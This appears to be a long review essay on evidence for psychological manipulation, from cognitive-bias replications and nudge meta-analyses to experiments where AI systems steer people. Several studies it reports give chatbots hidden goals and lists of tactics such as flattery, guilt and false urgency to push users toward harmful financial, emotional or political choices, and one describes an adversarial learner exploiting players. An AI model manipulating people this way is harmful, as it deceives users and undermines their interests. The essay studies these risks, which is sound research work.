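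Repetition can increase belief in a claim even among people who already hold the opposite view, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports. However, repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Democrats believe them less. Perhaps the results differ because Democrats knew who was speaking and distrusted him, in which case a covert source would have an advantage over an open one.

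### The replication record

Psychology has had to withdraw confidence from many published effects since the early 2010s, because other laboratories repeated the experiments and got little or nothing. A bias that appears in a textbook, and therefore in a model's training data, may be one of these. Klein and colleagues used the same computerised procedure at every site, so differences in method between laboratories could not explain the results. Some of their findings were:

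| Effect | What the experimenters varied | Original d | Replication d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A high or low number before an estimate | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Allow or forbid | Whether a question asks about allowing or forbidding speeches against democracy | 0.65 | 1.96 |
| Framing | The disease problem, in lives saved or lost | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Sunk costs | Whether an imagined football ticket was paid for or free | 0.23 | 0.27 |
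| Imagined contact | Imagining a conversation with a member of another group | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Flag priming | An American flag in the background of photographs | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Currency priming | A faint picture of banknotes behind a questionnaire | 0.80 | −0.02 |

The original anchoring study had a different design, so its figure is not strictly comparable. The framing effect replicated at about half its original size, which corresponds to a gap of a little under 30 percentage points, compared with the 50 that Tversky and Kahneman found.

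The two effects that completely failed to replicate are both examples of priming, in which something people barely notice is supposed to shift their attitudes. In the flag study, participants estimated the time of day in four photographs, two of which contained a flag, and then supposedly gave more conservative answers about abortion and gun control. This is close to the popular image of psychological warfare, in which a hidden stimulus changes a person's politics. The effects that did replicate are more ordinary and depend on what a question says or which number it contains, both of which the reader can see.

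A later project, *Many Labs 2*, repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, and 15 of them replicated. A propagandist who picked one of these effects at random would have had a roughly even chance of choosing one that works at all.

### The dispute over nudges

Evidence on actual behaviour comes mostly from studies of nudges, such as defaults, reminders and statements about what others do. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 447 effect sizes from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43. Other researchers soon objected that this average mostly reflected which studies get published. A small study reaches statistical significance only if it happens to observe a large effect, and studies without a significant result often go unpublished. The effects reported in small published studies are therefore inflated.

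Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data by fitting many models of this selection and giving the most weight to those that best predicted the results. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that provide information, it fell to 0.00, and the data were about 34 times as likely if the true average was zero as if it was not. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, it was 0.12 and the evidence was inconclusive. The title slightly overstates the results. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the overall average was 0.11, with weak evidence for a real effect.

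Data Colada, a blog by researchers who check published work, argued that neither average is meaningful because the studies are too different. The largest effect in the collection (d = 3.08) came from a cafeteria where customers ate more when they were served bigger portions. Collins's *How big is the effect of a nudge?* describes a much smaller effect, from messages that asked people to register as organ donors. The best message raised registrations by about 30%, but so few people registered that it changed the decision of fewer than one viewer in a thousand (d = 0.05). A propagandist's options look much more like the donor messages than the bigger portions.

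The most recent objection to the correction comes from Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), which points out that 91% of the observed effects are positive. The models that correct for unpublished studies assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies that nearly as many nudges backfire as work, and that most of those that backfire went unpublished. But the same data could arise with hardly any missing studies if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. The data alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Even under the models' assumptions, effects in the intended direction average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

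That is a fair criticism of the claim that nudges never work, but it helps an attacker less, because an attacker must choose a message before knowing whether it will belong to the successful half. Szaszi and colleagues conclude that experts cannot reliably predict this, and cite an estimate that 95% of nudge effects lie between −0.92 and 1.08. A system that learned from each person's reactions might do better than an expert guessing in advance, which is one reason to test AI persuaders directly.

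Pooling even more studies has not settled the debate. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27, but it fell to almost zero after a correction for small studies, which may be too strong a correction.

DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of unpublished studies by obtaining the results of every trial run by two American government teams that design nudges. In 126 of these trials, with over 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute the gap mainly to selective publication and small samples, and partly to differences between the nudges, since the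 government teams relied more on letters and emails and the academics more on personal contact.

The 1.4-percentage-point effect is probably the best figure in this literature for a first estimate of what a mass campaign of written messages could do. At that rate, a letter to a million people changes what 14,000 of them do, which could matter in a close election. But the letters came from public agencies that already had people's addresses, and they mostly asked for things like enrolling in a savings plan, so a hostile campaign would probably struggle to match that effect.

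### From the laboratory to a campaign

Participants in an experiment read the statement on the screen because that is their task. People outside an experiment can scroll past it, as almost everyone did when Chen and colleagues advertised their chatbot.

Some biases persist when participants are rewarded, which weakens the objection that the experiments' stakes were too low. Tversky and Kahneman repeated some of their problems with real money and found similar choices, and Ye and colleagues report that the illusory truth effect persists when people earn rewards for accuracy. But the prizes were small. In one set of problems, one participant in ten played for $30 or $45, which is weak evidence of how people decide whether to leave a city under attack.

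A single choice is also easier to influence than a habit. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* pooled 41 studies of attempts to change what people eat and found an average effect size of 0.07. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence that when households stop receiving reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours', the reports' effect shrinks by 10% to 20% a year. A campaign to keep voters at home on election day needs only one choice from each of them, whereas making a population distrust its institutions for years is more like changing a habit.

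The same article mentions that whether a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours, which is a problem for the idea of nudging an adversary. Most people want to save for retirement but put it off, whereas far fewer have a similar unfulfilled wish to surrender. A hostile campaign may therefore do better by exploiting doubts and grievances that its audience already has.

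Competing influences dilute any single message further. Szaszi and colleagues cite the piranha theorem, named for the idea that a tank cannot hold many large piranhas because they would eat each other. If dozens of small cues each had a large and independent effect on behaviour, they would constantly interfere with one another, so most of them must have small effects on average. Laboratory experiments remove the other cues, but in an election or a war the opposing side supplies as many as it can.

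The effect of culture is less certain. Klein and colleagues found that most effects hardly differed between American and foreign samples, or between the laboratory and the internet. Results for the disease problem varied no more between sites than would be expected by chance. One exception was a test in which people read the same quotation attributed to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. They agreed with it more when it was attributed to Washington, but the difference was smaller outside the United States. This suggests that the underlying tendency is more consistent across cultures than the material that triggers it, so an attacker would need local knowledge to choose that material. Most of the samples came from Western, educated and fairly rich societies. Nearly all the articles on repetition that Ye and colleagues collected report research from Europe or North America.

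### Trained decision-makers

Training and intelligence do not reliably protect people from these biases. Tversky and Kahneman found the reversal in the disease problem among physicians and university faculty as well as students. Ye and colleagues note that repetition affects people regardless of cognitive ability, and even when they know enough to recognise a statement as false.

Research on nudges aimed at professionals comes largely from medicine. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* pooled 37 studies of prompts that encourage clinicians to talk with patients about what they want from their treatment. The prompts multiplied the odds of a conversation by about 4.2. But the multiplier in a new study would probably fall between 0.37, a clear reduction, and almost 47, and none of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias. The prompts also reminded clinicians of something their profession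 already expects of them, so the results don't show that nudges could persuade a doctor to act against a patient's interests.

The evidence about military officers and officials is mostly indirect. Like the physicians, they are educated adults with specialist knowledge, so it would be surprising if they were immune to framing. But they rarely decide alone or from a single description. If staff had to state both the lives saved and the lives lost under each option, they would remove the difference in wording that the disease problem depends on, whether or not any individual officer is biased.

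Experience seems to improve people's predictions when they can see clear results. DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners to predict the average effect of the government trials. The median forecast was 4 points, almost three times the true figure, but the median among people who worked with nudges professionally was 1.95. They had presumably seen many trials fail. Commanders almost never get to make the same decision a hundred times and compare the results, so years of service may not correct their judgment in the same way.

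## Experiments in which AI systems try to manipulate people

Researchers have used laboratory games, and more recently conversations with chatbots, to test whether an AI system can push people towards an option that the researchers picked in advance. Unlike a commander, a player in a laboratory game can make the same decision a hundred times, and a machine can learn from every choice. One system had no psychological theory and learned only from records of people's choices. Others were language models instructed to persuade, and some of those also received instructions about manipulative tactics. Comparing these systems helps to show whether knowledge of human biases makes an AI system more effective than a persuasive goal alone.

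### Learning to steer people from their choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built their system in two steps. They first trained a neural network to imitate people playing a simple game. The network receives a player's past choices, with the rewards that followed, and predicts the next choice. Training adjusts the network to make this total as small as possible:

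L = −Σ log π(a)

Here a is the choice a player made, π(a) is the probability the network assigned to it, and the sum covers every choice by every player. A choice to which the network assigned a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the total, while one at 10% adds 2.3. The finished network stands in for a human player.

In the second step, another system, called the adversary, trains on the stand-in, because it needs far more practice than human volunteers could provide. The adversary controls what the player sees or earns. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries many actions and comes to favour those that bring it a numerical reward. It receives the reward when the stand-in does what the researchers want, such as choosing the left-hand square. The researchers tried the adversary on real people only after this training, recruiting them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace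 for small paid tasks.

In the first of their three games, the player repeatedly chooses between two squares and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square will give a reward. It has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so neither square is better overall. The researchers trained the stand-in on the choices of 484 people and then tested the adversary on 157 others, who picked its target square 70% of the time. They compared this with an even split rather than with a second group of players, but a gap of 20 points is hard to explain by chance.

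In simulations, the adversary rewards the target square until the player settles on it, then uses up the other square's rewards when the player is unlikely to choose that square. Players who try the other square and get nothing tend to switch back on the next turn, so the adversary places a reward on the square they have just left, and they never find out it was there.

In the second game, players press a key when they see a common symbol and hold back when they see a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about how a particular player was doing. It moved more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that players did not become alert again. This raised the average number of errors in 350 rounds from 9.5 to 11.7. Dezfouli and colleagues reasonably point out that any change is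 an achievement in such a simple task. The result also suggests that an attacker who gets no feedback and controls only the timing can't do very much.

In the third game, which is about trust, the volunteer receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send some of them to the adversary. The experimenters triple whatever the volunteer sends, and the adversary decides how much to return. If the volunteer sends 10, the adversary receives 30. If it returns half, it keeps 15 and the volunteer ends the round with 25. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings returned generous amounts at first, particularly when the volunteer had sent little, then returned less, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that returned random amounts. The researchers also trained an adversary to equalise the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap, so the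 method can produce cooperation as well as exploitation.

Nobody had taught the adversary the swindler's tactic of building trust before abusing it. Its tactics were specific to how the participants played that game. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm reached only 58% against the human stand-in, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on the stand-in itself. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the weaknesses it exploited generalise the traditional cognitive biases, but they leave the relationship between the two to future research.

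People also differ in how easily such a system can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed two of these games with a simpler network and found that a measure of each player's behaviour beforehand predicted susceptibility fairly well (a correlation of −0.60). About 36% of players resisted. The measure could help an attacker choose targets, though George and colleagues propose using it to audit platforms for covert steering.

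Dezfouli, who worked at the Australian science agency CSIRO, called the research theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering" (CSIRO, 2021). For psychological warfare, calling it theoretical seems more accurate, because the method requires records from hundreds of people facing exactly the same choice, control over what they see or earn, and, in two of the three games, a response to each move. A gaming company or a social media platform could meet all of these requirements, but a hostile government trying to influence a general or an electorate usually meets none of them.

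### Hidden goals and lists of tactics

A chatbot can try to manipulate people through argument, without controlling their rewards. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 adults discuss everyday decisions with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. About half of them received financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and the others received emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful tracker, for example, seemed cheap but needed a subscription that eventually exceeded the buyer's budget. Participants rated the four options, talked with the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

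The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot:

- The neutral agent tried to help the user.
- The manipulative agent had a hidden goal. Its instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and nothing for the good one.
- The strategy-equipped agent had the same hidden goal, plus a list of 11 manipulation strategies from the psychological literature, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

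Both manipulative agents made harmful choices much more common and good ones rarer, but the list of strategies made almost no difference:

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Manipulative | Strategy-equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Finance: towards the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
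| Emotional: towards the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the results section of one version of the paper. The abstract of the same version gives 35.8% for the neutral agent in finance and 62.3% for the manipulative one. The results section is probably right, because its figures fit the effect size that the paper reports. This effect size, Cohen's h, compares two proportions:

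h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

With 61.4% and 28.3%, h is 0.68, as reported. With the abstract's figures it would be 0.54.

The latest version of the paper reports odds ratios instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. If 61.4% of decisions in one group move towards harm and 28.3% do in the other, the odds are 1.59 and 0.39, so the raw odds ratio is about 4. The latest version evidently calculates the ratio differently, and gives 5.24 for the manipulative agent in finance and 7.96 for the strategy-equipped one. For emotional decisions, the ratios are 5.52 and 5.71. It describes the findings as preliminary and reports "no clear evidence" that the strategies add anything.

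The experiment was too small to show that the strategies make no difference. In finance, the two groups with manipulative agents had 38 people each, and each person made three decisions. A rough calculation from the percentages gives a 95% confidence interval from about 15 percentage points fewer harmful choices with the strategies to about 11 points more. The true interval is probably wider, since three decisions by the same person are not independent. The participants' ratings are also inconclusive. Relative to the neutral agent, the manipulative agent with strategies raised ratings of its preferred option more than the one without strategies did in finance (d = 0.68 against 0.48), but less for emotional decisions (0.34 against 0.56).

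Like the other agents, the manipulative agent without the list of strategies received the participant's scores on a short personality test. Its instructions were to reason about the person's beliefs and emotions, and about the vulnerabilities that might go with that personality. Sabour and colleagues therefore compared a manipulator that had a list of strategies with one that had to think of its own.

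When the agent had the list of strategies, it mostly chose pleasant ones. In finance, about 30% of its replies tried to make the harmful option feel rewarding, while only 3% created false urgency. Using the strategies may also have made the manipulation easier to notice. Although Sabour and colleagues did not ask about ulterior motives, 29% of the participants who discussed finance with the agent that had the list mentioned signs of influence, compared with 13% for the manipulative agent without it and none for the neutral agent. The difference between the two manipulative agents could be due to chance, and most participants still described both as helpful.

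Sabour and colleagues also tested whether 27 personal and situational factors made people easier to manipulate. They found one significant factor among the 27 for each kind of decision, about as many as chance alone would produce. In finance, for example, harmful changes were more common among people with low self-esteem. These results would give an attacker little help in choosing victims by personality.

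### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The largest of these experiments, by Akbulut and colleagues, had 10,101 participants. It consisted of nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United States, the United Kingdom and India). The model was Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind had already used some of the results to judge it against the company's own risk threshold.

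Each study had three groups. In the explicitly steered group, the researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use specific manipulative cues. In the non-explicitly steered group, they gave it a hidden goal but didn't tell it to use cues, and they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The control group had no chatbot and turned over cards with one-sided arguments.

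Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if the person began on the opposite side from the model and crossed the midpoint. They counted it as strengthened if the person began neutral or on the model's side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80 or higher.

The experiments also measured what participants were willing to do. Participants could sign a petition, or ask to see a financial or health adviser. In the American policy study, they could also donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could invest an extra bonus in the strategy they had just chosen, and in health, they could exchange part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement.

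The results are odds ratios relative to the cards. In finance, for example, 153 of the 435 people in the control group who could flip did so, which gives odds of 0.54. In the explicitly steered group, 327 of 502 flipped, which gives odds of 1.87. The odds ratio is 1.87 / 0.54, or about 3.4. A value of 1 would mean that the chatbot worked no better than the cards. In each cell below, the first number is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering:

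| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Petition or adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The chatbot changed beliefs more reliably than it changed behaviour. In public policy, explicit steering raised the share of beliefs that flipped from 31% to 49%, but the share of people who donated rose only from 12% to 15%, which was not statistically significant. The only clear effect on how people used their money was in finance, where 62% invested their extra bonus, compared with 52% in the control group.

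Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but this is relative to cards that differed greatly in their own effect. The finance cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of the people who read them, while the health cards, which were presented as reviews from a focus group, strengthened the beliefs of 58%. The explicitly steered chatbot strengthened the beliefs of 49% in finance and 59% in health. The very large odds ratio in finance is therefore due in large part to weak cards, and does not show that people are easier to manipulate about money than about medicine.

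A more general problem is that the control group had no neutral chatbot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the hidden goal from the effect of having a conversation. People may take in more when they can ask questions, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge for finance. Sabour and colleagues did include a neutral chatbot and still found large effects, so conversation alone is unlikely to explain the results, although their neutral chatbot tried to guide people towards the good option.

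The comparison between the two steered groups doesn't have this problem, because both had a chatbot. Explicit and non-explicit steering did not differ significantly in nine of the table's 12 cells. Explicit steering strengthened more beliefs in finance (49% against 42%) and in health (59% against 50%), and it also flipped more beliefs in health (55% against 41%). In health, the non-explicitly steered chatbot strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

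In the health results, the explicitly steered chatbot may have persuaded more people because it was less tedious, rather than because it was manipulative. Participants rated the non-explicitly steered chatbot in health at 2.78 out of 5 for knowledge, compared with more than 4 in the other subjects, and found it very repetitive. The explicitly steered version scored 3.32 for knowledge and was somewhat more engaging. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

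The instruction to manipulate may still have had some effect elsewhere. Explicit steering has the higher odds ratio in 11 of the 12 cells and ties in the other. The 12 outcomes are not independent, since the same people contributed to several of them, but the pattern fits a small advantage better than none. The cause of any such advantage is unclear, because Akbulut and colleagues mention the instruction not to deceive only for the non-explicit group, so the two groups may have differed in honesty as well as in tactics.

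### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas British and American participants differed from each other in five of 12. On policy and health, people in India were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign petitions, ask for an adviser or part with money.

The comparisons combine all three groups, including the people who saw only cards, so they show that Indian participants responded differently to the whole experiment, not that AI manipulation works differently in India. Perhaps Indian participants were more willing to sign or donate regardless of what they had read. The material also differed, because the policies in India concerned farm subsidies, the minimum wage and gig workers, while British participants considered policies on subjects such as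 high-speed rail and private school fees. The safest conclusion is the one Akbulut and colleagues draw, that a test in one country doesn't show what a model will do in another. A propagandist who tests messages at home before sending them abroad has the same difficulty.

### Manipulative cues and their effects

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by having another language model search Gemini's replies for eight cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, social pressure, false promises, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. If cues were spread randomly across replies, about 84% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one under explicit steering, compared with about 37% under non-explicit steering.

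In public policy, the only subject in which the researchers counted cues, a more than threefold difference in the number of cues hardly affected the outcomes, so propensity was a poor guide to efficacy. This was clearest for donations, which 175 of 1,193 people made after explicit steering and 174 of 1,192 made after non-explicit steering. With groups of this size, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of more than about four percentage points.

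The evidence for that conclusion is narrow, because nobody counted the cues in finance and health, where explicit steering did work better on some measures. Propensity could still predict efficacy in those subjects but not in politics, where people already have opinions to defend.

Individual cues had mixed associations with belief change. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour.

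These are correlations within conversations, so they don't show that fear appeals backfire or that maligning people works. A model may appeal to fear because the person is already resisting, and it may malign opponents more readily when the person has already complained about them. To test whether particular cues have these effects, researchers would have to assign them at random, as psychologists do in experiments on framing and repetition.

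The counts are also uncertain. The model that searched for cues agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases with no obvious negatives. Experts agreed only slightly with the model and not at all with the ordinary raters. If people can't agree on whether a sentence is an appeal to fear or a fair warning, errors in counting will hide some of the real relationship between cues and outcomes.

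### Invented stakes and paid volunteers

The stakes in these experiments were invented because the researchers could not ethically do people real harm. Sabour and colleagues asked participants to choose on behalf of a hypothetical user. Payment did not depend on choosing well, although the researchers gave a bonus for good dialogue and timely completion. Participants who would not have to live with a bad fitness tracker may have gone along with the chatbot just to be agreeable. The DeepMind participants at least believed that they were giving up real money, but the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictional. Most of the choices also had no wrong answer, so a person who moved savings from a stable fund to a risky one was influenced but not obviously harmed.

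*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) avoided both weaknesses. Participants earned more if they made better investment decisions, and one option was always better than the other (University of Bayreuth, 2026). They put a fixed amount into a fund in every period and chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller percentage at the end.

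Suppose provider A charges 1 per purchase and 5% of the final value, while provider B charges 4 and 1%, and both earn identical returns. For someone who invests 100 each time, B is better whatever the market does, because it leaves 96 × 0.99 = 95.04 before returns, while A leaves 99 × 0.95 = 94.05. For someone who invests 50, A is better, with 46.55 against 45.54. Each investor has a right answer, but few people would see it at a glance.

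Compared with no advice, a chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The effect was about as strong when participants knew that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their decision. Therefore, neither real payment nor a warning about the adviser's motives makes people immune, at least when they can't easily check the advice.

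Greubel and colleagues also compared the chatbot with human advisers who earned a commission, so their experiment is one of the few here that provide some evidence about uplift. When both promoted the worse provider, the bank's chatbot reduced correct choices by 13.6 points more than the human advisers did. Most of these advisers were amateurs, and those who worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot but did not match it. Humans and chatbots used similar arguments, mostly about fees, and the researchers tentatively attribute the difference to better argumentation. An attacker who already employs skilled persuaders would gain less from a chatbot than one who relies on amateurs, but might still gain something.

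*The Illusion of Choice* reports an even larger effect. People's decisions became up to 50 percentage points less accurate when an AI adviser drew on planted sources and had instructions to reframe the evidence. Some of that drop presumably comes from the false evidence, which would also mislead a careful reasoner.

The paid volunteers in these experiments differ from the targets of a hostile campaign, mostly in ways that make the danger look greater than it is. They had to keep talking for at least five or ten turns, had no loyalties to a fictional fund, and heard nobody argue the other side. The researchers measured their views straight after the conversation, when an effect is likely to be strongest. Sabour and colleagues introduced a bias in the opposite direction by excluding, for ethical reasons, people with mental or physical illnesses, some of whom may be easier to manipulate than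 the average volunteer.

### Whether knowledge of biases adds anything

Giving the chatbots a persuasive goal had a large effect in these experiments, and instructions about manipulation added little or no detectable effect. These results don't rule out that knowledge of human biases helps an AI persuader, because every chatbot tested already had that knowledge. GPT-4o and Gemini had learned about flattery, fear and social pressure from their training text, and could use them without being given a list.

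Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk to simulated participants. Unlike the human studies, these tests included a neutral version of Gemini whose only task was to help the participant reach a decision. Manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of the neutral version's replies, in 22.3% of replies when Gemini had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and in 64.5% when it had both the goal and the instruction. The goal by itself seems to be enough to bring out some manipulation, although simulated people don't behave like real ones and the rates were higher than in the human studies.

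The experiments therefore test whether it helps to tell a model that already knows about human biases to use that knowledge. Testing the effect of the knowledge itself would require two models that were equally good at conversation, only one of which had learned about human biases. None of these experiments included that comparison, which would be hard to arrange because ordinary novels and advertisements also contain a good deal of practical psychology.

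Another explanation is that the arguments account for most of the persuasion and the tactics add little. Participants in finance and health were choosing between unfamiliar options, and a fluent adviser can persuade them without manipulative tactics by stressing the advantages of one option and the drawbacks of the other. Humans and chatbots made similar arguments in the Bayreuth experiment, which fits this explanation, as does research on political persuasion that finds factual content to be the main influence. One-sided facts can still manipulate people when the adviser hides the goal, but this kind of manipulation would not show up in a count of manipulative cues.

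The games of Dezfouli and colleagues support the same doubt. Their adversary steered people by learning from their behaviour, with no list of biases and no language. Data about particular people may be more useful than general psychology to an attacker that can observe their repeated choices. In most wars an attacker can't do this and may have only general psychology to use, and these experiments give little reason to think that describing it to a model makes the model much more persuasive.

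A person who wants to mislead others through a chatbot apparently needs only to give it a goal, so a lack of training in psychology or manipulation is no longer much of a barrier. But this applies to chatbots that people have chosen to consult. Akbulut and colleagues explicitly exclude the use of models to write material for influence campaigns, where a reader may see a single post and cannot ask it questions.

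## Experiments on political persuasion and tailored messages

AI models can change political opinions with single messages, but conversations have a larger effect. In three experiments with 4,829 participants in total, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that AI-written messages shifted opinions on policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A message that someone reads to the end therefore has roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation, which is still substantial for an influence campaign that can only post messages.

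Some of these studies report movement on a scale from 0 to 100, and others report the share of people who change sides. If everyone in a group moves from 30 to 40 on a scale of support, the average rises by 10 points but nobody changes sides. Below, "points" refers to the 0-to-100 scale and "percentage points" to shares of people.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns without losing their pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

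The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.50 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
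| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from its main collection of text. Post-training affected persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in scale did. Among models that large companies had post-trained in their own ways, bigger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

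An attacker would not need access to the largest models. A small open-weight model that could run on a laptop improved from about 6 points to about 9 when the second model chose its replies, matching or beating the older GPT-4o. But the second model had learned from more than 56,000 conversations in which the researchers had measured how far people's opinions moved, and few attackers have data like that.

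Telling the model to use facts worked better than the seven other instructions, several of which came from the psychology of persuasion. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a sympathetic exchange of personal experiences, both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

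When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate by the researchers' test. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. In such conversations, the models made about 22 checkable claims, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

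### Voters in three elections

People may never have formed a firm opinion on most of these issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tried the harder task of changing how people vote. Before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

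Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, highlight that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. They put this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The ratio is only approximate because the advertisements were tested in other experiments with other participants.

The effect on stated votes was smaller. In the United States, people who had talked with the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than people who had talked with the pro-Trump model. This figure combines the effects of two models arguing for opposing candidates. When the same people were compared before and after their conversations, Harris gained 2.1 percentage points from the pro-Harris model and Trump gained 1.4 from the pro-Trump model.

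In Canada and Poland, people who had talked with opposing models differed by 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the candidate. Perhaps voters there had heard less about the candidates, or had weaker loyalties, than Americans, who had Trump on the ballot for the third time.

In the American experiment, each model also made its own candidate's supporters say they were more likely to vote, by between 2 and 3 points on average. Many participants had already said they were certain to vote, which left little room for an increase. The models had no significant effect on opponents' intention to vote, so the experiment provides no evidence that a chatbot can easily persuade them to stay at home.

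About a third of the change in opinion remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. That is close to the 36% to 42% that Hackenburg and colleagues found after a month.

Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but it still persuaded some of them. A more specific warning may help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can instruct models to persuade and that models may present information selectively. The warning reduced belief change by about 48% in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the Bayreuth investment experiment, however, disclosing that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest made little difference. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why their results differed,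 but people may resist persuasion better when they know how an adviser might mislead them.

### Models against human persuaders

None of this shows that AI models give a propagandist more persuasive power than hired people would. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; sometimes cited under the name of co-author Philipp Schoenegger) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who earned money when they succeeded. Participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. In a live chat, a human or the model argued for either the right or the wrong answer to each question.

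Quiz takers working alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when humans argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did, a drop almost twice as large. Claude was also better than humans at steering people towards right answers, but by a smaller margin.

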